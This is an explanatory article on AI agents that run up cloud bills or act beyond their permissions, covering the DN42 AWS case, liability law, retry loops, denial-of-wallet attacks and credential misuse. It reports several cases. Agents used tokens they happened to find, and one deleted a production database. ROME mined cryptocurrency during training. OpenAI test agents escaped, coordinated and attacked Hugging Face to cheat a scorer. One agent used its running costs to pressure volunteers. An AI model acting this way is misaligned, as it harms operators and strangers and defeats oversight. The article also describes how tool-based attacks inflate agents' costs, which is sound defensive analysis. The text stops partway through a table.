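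The scan would also have been a nuisance. Many DN42 members have connections of between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second, which the agent's traffic could have swamped, although the agent described its plan as "unobtrusive". Members generally accept scans if the person running them announces them on the mailing list, lets people opt out and sends requests at a reasonable rate.

The agent rented the servers before anyone had approved its registration. While the servers sat idle, it repeatedly reminded the volunteers that the machines were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It used the cost to hurry the volunteers, although it could have shut the servers down and rented them again after joining.

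The agent also set up the same equipment many times. It used CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds whatever a template file lists. The operator later said that the agent kept deploying its template and that each deployment added another set of servers, load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand).

After about a day, the operator noticed several charges on their card and stopped the agent. DN42 had not connected the agent, so the scan never ran.

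The agent followed its instruction about repositories, even asking strangers to do its paperwork so that it could comply. It apparently had no such instruction about renting servers, and InfoQ reports that its key gave it full access to AWS. The only limit on the key that anyone has described was its expiry date. At the average rate of $272 an hour, another week would have brought the bill to more than $50,000.

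*An AI Agent Burned $6,531* argues that agents always choose the most expensive defensible reading of a goal because their training rewards it. One case can't support that, and the post offers no evidence about training. Lan Tian mentions another agent that submitted a correct request to join DN42 about two months earlier. Its network never came online, but nobody reported a huge bill.

### How DN42's members raised the cost

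Once members saw the plan, they stopped trying to help. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. This was a mild form of denial of wallet against an agent that had threatened to flood their network.

Members asked the agent to calculate how long its scan would take and asked for a way to opt out. The agent started a second agent to join their chat. It then built a website that recorded members' behaviour and assigned each a "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent the agent to a tarpit, a site that generates endless nonsense to waste automated visitors' time. The agent recognised the text as random words and reported that it contained no useful feedback.

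It is unclear how much these tricks cost the operator. Calculations and chat mostly use model tokens, which the model's provider would normally bill for. The members also tried to make the agent send more data out of AWS, which AWS charges for, but no published figure shows how much it sent. The operator attributed the AWS bill to the repeated deployments. Some of the members' requests may have prompted those deployments, but the agent had chosen the oversized servers on its own.

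The members may have saved the operator money by keeping the agent off the network. AWS charges customers about 5 cents a gigabyte to send very large volumes of data to the internet, and more per gigabyte for small volumes. Even at a tenth of its planned speed, the scan would have sent 4,500 gigabytes an hour and cost at least $225, about twenty times the hourly price of the five servers.

### What the $6,531 paid for

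Five servers account for very little of the bill. Holori's *AWS m8g.24xlarge Price* lists a server twice as large at $4.3085 an hour in AWS's Virginia region. The price per processor is the same in Holori's *AWS m8g.8xlarge Price*, so the agent's type should cost half as much, about $2.154 an hour. For a full day,

5 servers × $2.154 × 24 hours ≈ $258.50

The operator reported $6,531.30, about 25 times as much. Members guessed that the agent had used the Singapore region, where prices may differ, but the region can't explain a gap that large.

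The repeated deployments could explain it. If servers made up the entire bill, the agent must have had an average of 25 sets running all day, or about 126 servers with 6,000 processors in total. That seems like a lot for a hobbyist's account, since AWS limits how many processors each account can rent at once. One member spoke of 30 servers, which would have cost about $1,550 for the day. The remaining $6,270 or so would then have come from load balancers, Lambda functions, data transfer or something else, but nobody outside can tell how it splits up without an itemised invoice.

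The members' estimate that a $5-a-month server would have been enough is rough and assumes a scan of the addresses in use. These details hardly matter, because the agent's five servers would cost about $7,860 a month at list price without any duplicates, and the reported bill would pay for the small server for 109 years.

Choosing servers that were far too large would, on its own, have cost about $260 in a day, which is bearable. Most of the loss seems to have come from deploying them repeatedly without checking what was already running.

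### What customers owe under AWS's terms

The agent used a key that its operator had given it, and it doesn't seem to have broken any of AWS's rules. AWS bans customers from using its service to access other people's systems without permission, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. A scan that flooded DN42 might have led to complaints under AWS's rules, but renting servers and leaving them idle is allowed.

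Under AWS's customer agreement of June 2026, customers are responsible for all activity in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it and whether they, their employees or a third party carried it out. The only exception is activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement. The same clause therefore applies whether a thief uses a stolen key or an agent uses a valid one.

Another clause treats customers as having done anything they permit, assist or help "any person or entity" to do. ConductAtlas found the same wording in the version of 14 August. A program is arguably neither a person nor an entity, but that argument would help an operator little because the first clause already covers everything in the account. The agreement also lets customers share their private keys with "agents" who work for them, using the word in its older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

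The financial terms also favour AWS. The agreement limits each side's liability for most claims to what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months, so a small customer who blames AWS for a loss could recover little. The limit doesn't apply to the fees the customer owes, however large the bill. AWS may also charge 1.5% a month on late payments, which would be about $98 a month on the DN42 bill.

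AWS normally bills monthly, but it may bill sooner if it suspects fraud or thinks the customer may not pay. That could explain why the operator saw several charges within a day. If so, AWS had noticed something unusual and responded by collecting money, much as Google did during the attack on the tyre shop. The agreement also allows, but doesn't require, AWS to suspend an account whose use could be fraudulent.

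Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally make customers responsible, under their terms, for the use of their accounts. OpenAI applied this rule to dev112's own agent, and Google applied it to the theft from the Mexican startup.

### How refunds work in practice

Customers often pay less than they owe because providers grant refunds as a favour. According to the operator, AWS cut the DN42 bill by 71%, to $1,894.

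Other customers have had similar results after honest mistakes. *Good news! AWS === FML refund!* describes a bill that had already reached $1,102 when an alert set for $20 arrived. AWS refunded 83% after a long correspondence. In *The AWS Bill Heard Around the World*, Short describes a $2,700 bill for a 13-gigabyte disk image that a content delivery network (a service that keeps copies of files close to users) kept trying and failing to store. AWS waived the whole amount, and Short thinks it will probably do the same for anyone who makes such a mistake for the first time.

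These stories don't show how often AWS refuses refunds, because people may be more likely to write about getting one than about being refused. Most of the reports also don't explain how AWS set the amount. The University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* treats refunds as something to request after a large, unexpected overrun, typically in the thousands of dollars, and gives advice on controlling costs before explaining how to request one.

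AWS can afford to be generous with refunds for idle servers. It kept $1,894 of the DN42 bill, so it lost money only if the equipment cost more than that to supply. Refunding stolen model use probably costs more, because the thief's customers have used computing time and a marketplace such as Bedrock may also owe money to the company that made the model.

A refund also doesn't fix what caused the bill. Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, describes how Maciej Pocwierz created a storage folder whose name happened to be a placeholder in a popular program. Copies of that program sent it 100 million requests in a day. AWS refused the requests but still charged $5 per million, or $500 for the day. It refunded Pocwierz "as an exception", so other customers could still be charged in the same way. After the story spread, AWS stopped charging customers for refused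 requests from outsiders.

About an hour after stopping the DN42 agent, its operator also emailed the mailing list to ask the other members for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The operator argued that they deserved a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The members refused. They had never agreed to pay for anything, and had spent much of the previous day trying to make the agent more expensive to run.

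### Who is responsible for a program's mistakes

The operator's argument would probably fail in court too. The law that applies depends on where the customer lives and which AWS company they deal with, and the operator's country is unknown. But courts and legislatures have dealt with automated purchases for decades and generally hold the person who uses a program responsible for what it does.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the act, a program that acts without anyone reviewing each step is an "electronic agent", and it can make binding contracts even if no human knows about them. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

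The drafters' commentary allows that programs may one day act autonomously and that courts may then read the law differently. An operator could argue that programs now do act autonomously, since nobody told the DN42 agent to rent those particular servers. But someone still has to pay, and the agent has no money. A court that excused the operator would have to move the loss to AWS, which supplied what the agent ordered, or to whoever made the model or the agent software. The operator would need a separate reason to hold any of them liable, such as a defect in the software.

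The model law also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 on a website that gives them no chance to correct the error. This rule doesn't protect people from their own automated systems.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case concerned bad advice rather than purchases, but the airline's excuse was similar to the DN42 operator's.

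The other case, *Quoine v B2C2*, did involve a costly automated transaction. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the exchange had no right to reverse the deals. To decide whether the party that gained had known about the other side's mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known, since a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense. On similar reasoning, the DN42 operator would have to show that somebody at AWS knew the orders were a mistake. This would be hard to prove, because AWS received valid requests for servers that it rents to many customers.

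### Why credit cards are different

Anthropic's comparison of an API key to a credit card number is accurate about what a thief can do with it, but not about who pays. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Had the same rule covered the Mexican startup's API key, the startup would have owed at most $50 instead of $82,314.

The rule generally doesn't help victims of key theft, even those who pay by credit card. The thief uses the key, and the provider then charges the card for activity that the customer has agreed to pay for, so the card company has no unauthorised card use to reverse. The customer can dispute the charge, but the provider may close the account or demand the money another way.

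The rule wouldn't have helped the DN42 operator even if it had covered API keys. Card use counts as unauthorised only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. In *Martin v. American Express* (Alabama appeals court, 1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. He had also asked American Express in writing not to let the account exceed $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit didn't apply because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily. An operator who gives an agent a key is in much the same position, and the DN42 operator doesn't seem to have set even a spoken limit.

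Card law has also affected how hard companies work to prevent fraud. A card issuer that can't pass a loss on to the cardholder has a reason to watch for and block odd purchases. The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore described a similar effect with cash machines in a 2006 article in *Science*. American banks generally had to pay when a customer disputed a withdrawal, unless they could prove the customer was wrong. British banks could more easily blame the customer, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggested that the British banks had become careless because they knew complaints wouldn't cost them much. The two countries' banks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

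Cloud customers are more like the British bank customers, because they bear the loss by default. They therefore have the strongest reason to set spending limits, but many don't know they need them until the first bad bill. The provider sees every request as it arrives and could build a limit once for all its customers, but it earns money from runaway use unless it grants a refund.

There are good reasons not to copy the card rule exactly. If providers had to absorb every unwanted charge, some customers would stop looking after their keys, and others would use a service heavily and then blame a thief or a faulty agent, which the provider couldn't easily disprove. Providers would also cut off unusual activity more quickly, which could take down a shop's website when its sales suddenly jump.

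A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The customer would pay for everything up to a limit they chose, and the provider would pay for anything beyond it. A dishonest customer could gain little, since the provider could stop the service at the limit. The provider would also have a reason to update its billing data faster. Under Google's Gemini cap, the customer currently pays for any overrun.

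Under that rule, the DN42 operator would still have had to choose a limit. When they stopped the agent after the charges arrived, they promised to replace it with a smaller one that would have a restricted AWS key and scan at no more than 100 megabits per second. Neither restriction was a spending limit, and according to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

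## Agents caught in loops, by accident and by attack

Most of the DN42 bill seems to have come from one action that the agent kept repeating. An accounting agent at a global financial-services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in a similar way but much faster, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report based on investigations and observations by Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group, reports the case. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

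### A corrupted record in a ledger

The company had deployed the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. When the agent found a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), it called a tool to format the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or passing it to a person, and each attempt set off more paid calls. Because the agent had direct read and write access to the company's billing databases, the loop also disrupted live transactions.

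The loop averaged about $3.33 a call and four calls a second. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, $3.33 covers more than 400,000 input tokens or more than 80,000 output tokens, and processing either would take far longer than a quarter of a second. So either many calls ran at the same time, or the expensive ones went to a paid service other than a language model. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which fits the first explanation, since each attempt may have started several more.

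The agent spent $50,000 an hour, more than 180 times the DN42 agent's rate. A spending cap that relied on ten-minute-old billing data would have let it overspend by about $8,300.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that two controls would have prevented most of the loss. The system would check a spending and call limit before each paid action, and the agent would stop and ask for help when it met an error it couldn't resolve. Both controls seem right for this case. Churchill also claims that adversarial testing could not have caught the problem because there was no attacker. That is true of tests that only imitate attackers, but software testers also routinely test programs with damaged records and broken tools, and such a test might well have set off the loop before the company deployed the agent.

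Narrower access would have helped protect the transactions, but it would not have capped the bill. An agent that could only propose corrections for a person to apply would not have changed the live data, but it could still have made 15,000 calls while working out what to propose.

### Two less reliable accounts

An often-repeated story from 2025 describes agents that kept sending each other messages for 11 days and ran up a bill of $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. The mechanism is plausible, because each agent's reply serves as a new request to the other, and the exchange continues until something outside it stops it. But the $47,000 is best treated as an anecdote. Retellings disagree on how many agents there were, and Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* attributes the same sum to subagents of Claude Code. That post also repeats other developers' stories, such as one about an agent that cost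 $12,000 after someone left it summarising code overnight, and it promotes a kind of cost-control tool that its author says doesn't exist yet.

The other account is more detailed but also hard to verify. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), a user asked OpenAI's Codex on 10 July 2026 to check the interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 child tasks, switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and moved on to server infrastructure, login systems, audits and release work. The user had no spending limits or alerts.

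Cross doesn't link to the user's own report, and the $78,000 is an estimate rather than a billed amount. Reportedly, 104 of the child tasks logged 147.9 billion tokens on the user's computer. If the whole $78,000 had paid for those tokens, they would have cost an average of $0.53 per million. *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (Vaughan, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens. So either nearly all the tokens were cached text, or the user's computer counted many more tokens than OpenAI would bill.

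Users can easily misread token counts. *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a Codex session that made 25,000 calls without a result. In the post, a user first described 9.31 billion tokens as billed, then withdrew the description. Cached text made up 97.9% of that total. At Fable 5.2's prices, the full count would cost about $74,000 without caching and about $3,400 with it.

Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs. The user recovered the metadata for about 2,550 older threads, but not the record of what happened in them. An agent could have caused this loss, but so could a bug in the test version of Codex that the user was running.

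Sajjad Khan's 2026 catalogue *Token Budgets* gives better evidence that overruns happen in many different systems. It describes 63 incidents since 2023. According to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, each entry quotes a public bug report or a statement by a user or maintainer and gives a dollar loss. The catalogue contains only reported cases, so it doesn't show how often agents overspend. Its categories include the main ways a small task becomes expensive, such as retries that never end and subagents that each spend the whole budget of the agent that started them.

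### Retries with no stopping rule

Retrying makes sense when an error is temporary. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average, or two for a service that fails half the time. When the cause is permanent, p is zero and the retries never succeed. The formatting tool in the accounting case may have failed on that record every time.

An agent can't always tell a temporary error from a permanent one, but a limit on attempts works for both. With a limit of m attempts, the chance of giving up on a temporary error is

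(1 − p)ᵐ

For p = 0.5 and m = 5, that is about 3%. The operator would have to look at a few extra failures, which costs much less than an endless loop.

The limit has to cover all the layers that retry. Suppose the agent tries a tool up to five times, the tool calls a web service up to five times per try, and the software that connects to the service makes up to five attempts per call. One permanent error then produces 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 requests, although nobody set a limit above five.

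Background jobs can retry for hours before anyone notices. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a user described a Codex feature that summarises recent screen activity. The feature didn't have permission to record the screen, and the logs showed the same permission error repeatedly. It still started summary sessions, at times one a minute, although each summary was meant to cover ten minutes. This is one user's reading of the logs, but it illustrates an error that retrying can't fix, because only the user could grant the permission.

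Requiring approval doesn't necessarily prevent loops. According to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex runs without a person present, an action that needs new approval fails and the error goes back to the parent agent. That is the safe result, but the parent still has to decide what to do next, and if it keeps asking for the same action, the operator pays for the model calls each time.

### Rereading a growing context

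A loop also gets more expensive with each step, because the model rereads the growing conversation, or context. If a session starts with a context of c tokens and each step adds d tokens, the total input over n steps is

n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2

The first term is the number of tokens the agent rereads from the starting material, such as instructions and tool descriptions. The second is the number it rereads from everything it has added since. With c = 10,000 and d = 2,000, the agent reads 10.9 million tokens in 100 steps and 163.6 million in 400, so four times as many steps use 15 times as much input.

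The table shows the effect at Fable 5.2's prices, excluding output costs and any charge for writing to the cache. The last column assumes that whenever the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, the software replaces it with a 20,000-token summary. That column includes the input needed to write the summaries.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Input tokens with summaries |
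|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $1.52 | $0.26 | 190,000 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $87 | $3.80 | 5.5 million |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $1,309 | $39 | 24.1 million |

Caching makes the 400-step session about 97% cheaper, but the saving depends on conditions that a faulty loop may break. Providers keep cached text for a limited time and reuse it only if everything before it is unchanged. If the software edits something near the start of the conversation, or waits too long between steps, the model processes the text again at full price. For some models, providers also charge extra to store text in the cache. The software developer Schmalbach notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has this charge and GPT-5.5 did not.

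Context compression replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which limits each step to reading about 100,000 tokens. The total cost then rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. But if the summary omits a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it.

Compression also removes an accidental limit on how long a loop can run. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so a session without compression eventually fills the context and stops. With a million-token maximum, the session in the table would stop after about 500 steps. A session that keeps summarising itself can loop for as long as somebody pays. The user with the 25,000 calls suspected a fault of this kind, in which Codex couldn't keep a stable context and kept starting again.

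An agent can run up these costs while it waits. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines Codex's goal mode, which keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. When the agent is waiting for something, such as a long test, goal mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the model checks whether the test has finished. Each check rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. With a 300,000-token context and a check every ten seconds, an hour of waiting would use 108 million input tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would cost about $22 with caching and $864 without. An ordinary script could wait for the test to finish and then call the model once.

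In Relux Works' archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens, averaging about 72 times as many per session as the rest. People probably choose goal mode for their longest jobs, so not all of that is waste.

### Subagents that start subagents

A single agent spends more as its context grows, while subagents multiply the number of contexts that somebody has to pay for. An agent with eight subagents produces "nine concurrent billing streams", as Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, puts it. If those subagents can start their own, the number grows exponentially. With b subagents per agent and D levels below the first, the total is

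1 + b + b² + … + bᴰ = (bᴰ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

For b = 8, one level gives 9 agents, two give 73 and three give 585. Nobody has published how the 826 tasks in the Codex account were arranged, but three or four levels could produce that many.

A limit on how many subagents run at once doesn't cap the total. Vaughan wrote in June that the command-line version of Codex allowed six at a time. Under such a limit, the other tasks wait their turn, so the spending takes longer and the operator has more time to notice, much as with a rate limit. To limit the total, the operator needs a cap on the number of levels, on the number of subagents started over the whole job, or on their combined spending.

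Subagents can also cost more than their tasks require because they inherit context from the parent. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user compared usage on two similar machines. The 360 subagents started from a long conversation on one machine used 2.6 times as much as the 352 started from a new session on the other. Another user had Codex search its own source code and found that, by default, each subagent received the parent's conversation history without some of the reasoning and tool records, which likely explains the difference.

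The size of a subagent's starting context matters because the subagent rereads it at every step. If a subagent runs for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, the loop formula gives a total of 2.95 million tokens read with a starting context of 10,000 tokens, and 12.45 million with one of 200,000. That is about four times as many tokens for the same work, though caching would reduce the difference in cost.

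The choice of model can have a larger effect. Vaughan (2026) reported in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* that a parent agent using GPT-5.6 Sol on its Ultra setting could not choose a cheaper model for a subagent. Even a small edit by a subagent therefore ran on Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, cost $1 and $6. If a subagent inherited both the long context and the expensive model, its input would cost about 21 times as much as necessary before any saving from caching. Vaughan described the software in July, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

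### Making an agent overspend on purpose

An outsider can use the same mechanisms to run up an operator's bill, an attack known as denial of wallet. The idea is older than today's agents. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on such attacks against agents that call tools, cites a 2021 article by Daniel Kelly, Frank Glavin and Enda Barrett that defined the threat for serverless computing. In serverless computing, a cloud provider runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each use.

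*Clawdrain* (2026) traces research on attacks against language models from single calls to agents. Engorgio and CRABS used specially written prompts to make one model call unusually slow or expensive, and *Breaking Agents* made agents repeat actions or take irrelevant ones. A cap on the length of each answer limits the damage from a single call, but an agent can make hundreds of calls that each stay below the cap.

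*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested an attack of this kind through tools. The researchers used an automated search to turn harmless MCP servers into malicious ones that drew the model into long exchanges. The agent still completed its task correctly, so a user who checked only the answer would have noticed nothing wrong. The attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and produced more than 60,000 tokens. Standard monitors often missed it.

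The loss on one query is probably smaller than the multiple suggests. If both figures came from the same test and cost rose in line with tokens, the normal query would have used about 90 tokens. At Fable 5.2's output price, 60,000 tokens cost $2.40. The attack becomes serious when it affects many queries. At 10,000 affected queries a day, a business would pay $24,000 a day. The experiment used simulated tools with fixed replies, and each task involved one tool and one user request. According to the paper, results may differ with real systems and longer jobs.

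*OverServe* (2026) gave an agent a tool that accurately reported whether some records were up to date, and added matching wording to the user's request. In three runs without background updates, a Qwen model finished with 5 tool calls, one of them a status check. When background updates kept changing the records, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and reached its limit of 40 turns every time. In another test, with a messaging task, the number of calls rose from 5 to 42, and the agent completed the task in all four runs.

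These tests are small, but they suggest that detection is difficult, because neither the tool's replies nor the finished task would reveal a problem. Eight times as many calls can also cost more than eight times as much. If each call is a step and the session follows the earlier example, going from 5 steps to 40 raises the input from 70,000 tokens to 1.96 million, or 28 times as much. The real multiple is probably lower because status replies are short. If each step added 200 new tokens instead of 2,000, the multiple would be about 11.

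*Beyond Max Tokens* recommends that future defences compare an agent's behaviour with a baseline of normal tool use. This could work for a narrow job that normally takes five calls, but it would be harder for a general coding agent, whose ordinary sessions vary widely. Some sessions in Relux Works' archive use 72 times as much as others, and an attack that multiplied the cost by eight could easily go unnoticed in an archive like that.

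The attacker also has to get the tool or text to the agent, but agents' operators often install add-ons written by strangers. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found malware in skills for OpenClaw, an agent program, that were disguised as legitimate automation packages (Pogorelec, 2026, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*). An attacker who can take over a machine can usually profit by stealing its keys and selling the access, so a pure denial-of-wallet attack mostly appeals to someone who wants to hurt the operator. A company that charges for each use of its tool could also profit from an agent that uses it too often, whether or not the company intended the overuse.

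### What a step limit leaves out

A limit on steps is easy to build and stops the simplest loops. The 40-turn limit ended the runs in *OverServe*. Churchill imagines the accounting agent stopping at call 200, which would have cost about $667 at its average price per call, instead of $50,000.

But a limit of N steps guarantees only that

loss ≤ N × m

where m is the most that a single step can cost. If nothing limits m, the bound isn't much use. In the 400-step session without caching, the first step costs 8 cents in input and the last costs $6.46. An attacker can raise the price earlier by getting the agent to read something long. A 100,000-token document at the start of a 100-step session would add ten million tokens of input and nearly double the total, although the agent takes exactly as many steps as before.

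A new model can also change the price of a step. Schmalbach found that sessions used 2.25 times as many tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.5, at the same price per token. Some of the increase may have come from extra steps, but an operator who based a step limit on old bills could still be allowing much more spending than intended.

Some steps also start spending that continues after the step ends. The DN42 agent deployed its template in one step, and the servers accrued hourly charges from then on. Stopping the agent at its next step would have left the servers running.

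A call limit is also less effective if it counts each subagent's calls separately. If an agent starts eight subagents and each of those starts eight more, the 73 agents could make 14,600 calls under a limit of 200 each. At the accounting agent's average price, those calls would cost about $48,700, nearly the whole loss that a 200-call limit was supposed to prevent. The count has to cover the whole job, as it does in the shared token budget that OpenAI added to Codex in 2026.

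Even a shared count can miss work that an agent starts some other way. Vaughan describes a bug report in which GPT-5.6 Sol launched new Codex tasks from the command line instead of using the built-in tool for subagents. A counter inside the original session might not include those tasks. A credential broker that forwards every paid request could count them all, provided the agent has no other key.

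## Agents that used credentials or computers nobody had given them

A spending limit on one key does not bind an agent that finds another. If an agent can reach k keys, and key i has Cᵢ left to spend before it hits its cap, the agent can spend up to

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ

plus whatever billing lag lets through. If one of the keys has no cap, the total has none either. Some of the keys may belong to strangers, who then get the bill.

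The Codex session that spent about $453 of dev112's money had access to two such keys. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 writes that the agent's scripts could call either OpenAI or Gemini, and that both companies billed for the work. A spending cap on the OpenAI key would not have limited charges to the Gemini key. dev112 writes that "nothing in the stack distinguishes can from may", and the session's instructions were to keep working until its batch was complete.

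### Overpersistence and resource acquisition

The simpler explanation for such behaviour is overpersistence. When something blocks its task, the agent tries whatever might get it past the block, including things a person would have asked about first.

The other explanation goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro considered systems that choose the actions they expect to best serve a goal. All computation and physical action take time, space, matter and energy, so a system can pursue almost any goal better with more of these. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources even if nobody told it to, and it has no reason to avoid harming others unless its goal includes their interests. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would try to break into other machines.

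In symbols, let V(r) be the best result the system can expect with resources r. If it can leave extra resources unused, V never falls as r grows. Taking an extra amount Δ is worthwhile when

V(r + Δ) − V(r) > c

where c is the cost of taking it, measured against the same goal and including the risk that somebody notices and shuts the system down. The argument is weak for small tasks, because more resources add nothing once the task is finished. It is also weak if training has given the system a strong reason to stay within its permissions, which raises c.

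The two explanations predict somewhat different behaviour. An overpersistent agent should take what seems necessary to get past the blocked step and stop when the task is done. An agent that acquires resources for Omohundro's reason should also take things it has no immediate use for, and keep them. The difference shrinks when the task is impossible and the agent won't give up, because nothing it takes will complete the task, so it keeps taking more.

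### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from real customers. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its job.

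PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway then deleted the production database and all the volume-level backups. PocketOS had created the access token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting data.

Crane puts much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. According to a summary on daily.dev, Railway agrees that an agent used an access token stored on disk to delete the volume. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that people had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

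Why the agent did this is less certain. Crane presents a written "confession" from the agent, but a model explaining itself afterwards is producing a plausible answer to an accusation and may have no reliable access to what caused its earlier choice. The agent's behavior fits overpersistence well, because it looked for a credential when a step failed, used it for that step, and destroyed a resource instead of gaining one.

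The same model had done similar things before. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, described cases from use inside the company. In one, the model found a GitHub access token that it knew belonged to someone else and used it instead of asking its user to log in. In another, it used a Slack access token it had found on the machine to post a question from its user's account. In these cases too, the model was trying to finish an assigned job.

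### ROME and the mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a model for running agents. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

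The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, and when the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, through which someone could have controlled the server remotely. The researchers also report that the agent used GPUs, the processors that train and run models, to mine cryptocurrency, although no task called for the mining or the connection.

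The paper interprets these actions as "instrumental side effects" of training, which sounds much like Omohundro's argument. But it doesn't give the agent's reasoning, the tasks it was working on, the number of episodes, the amount mined or the owner of the outside computer, so it's hard to tell whether the agent mined in order to use the money for something.

Overpersistence doesn't explain the mining well, because cryptocurrency would hardly help a coding agent pass its tests. Resource acquisition explains why an agent might want money in general, but the paper doesn't describe ROME holding or spending any. If mining had helped ROME earn rewards, it should have become more common during training, but the researchers saw no clear pattern over time.

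The mining may have a more mundane explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many unusual actions, and ROME may have imitated mining scripts from its training data. It could also have installed a software package with a hidden miner. According to the logs, the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, but it could have done so by deliberate choice or by running someone else's malicious code. The incident is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent in training can divert expensive computers without being told to, but weak evidence about why it does so.

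The team responded by building training examples in which the agent has a chance to breach security but acts safely. It also tightened restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is much better documented, and the records include the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular weakness in a program, with tens of thousands of agents at once. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service with credentials they found.

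*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

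OpenAI's technical report lists what they reached:

- At Hugging Face, they used credentials that users had accidentally made public, ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- At the cloud company Modal, they took over a customer's application and used it as a base for reaching other sites.
- At a company that OpenAI doesn't name, they stored stolen credentials and other files in a user's account.
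- At OpenAI itself, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and created load balancers on the company's cloud account.

The attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercise, but they believed the scorer would check their method, and they hoped Hugging Face held information about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

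Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
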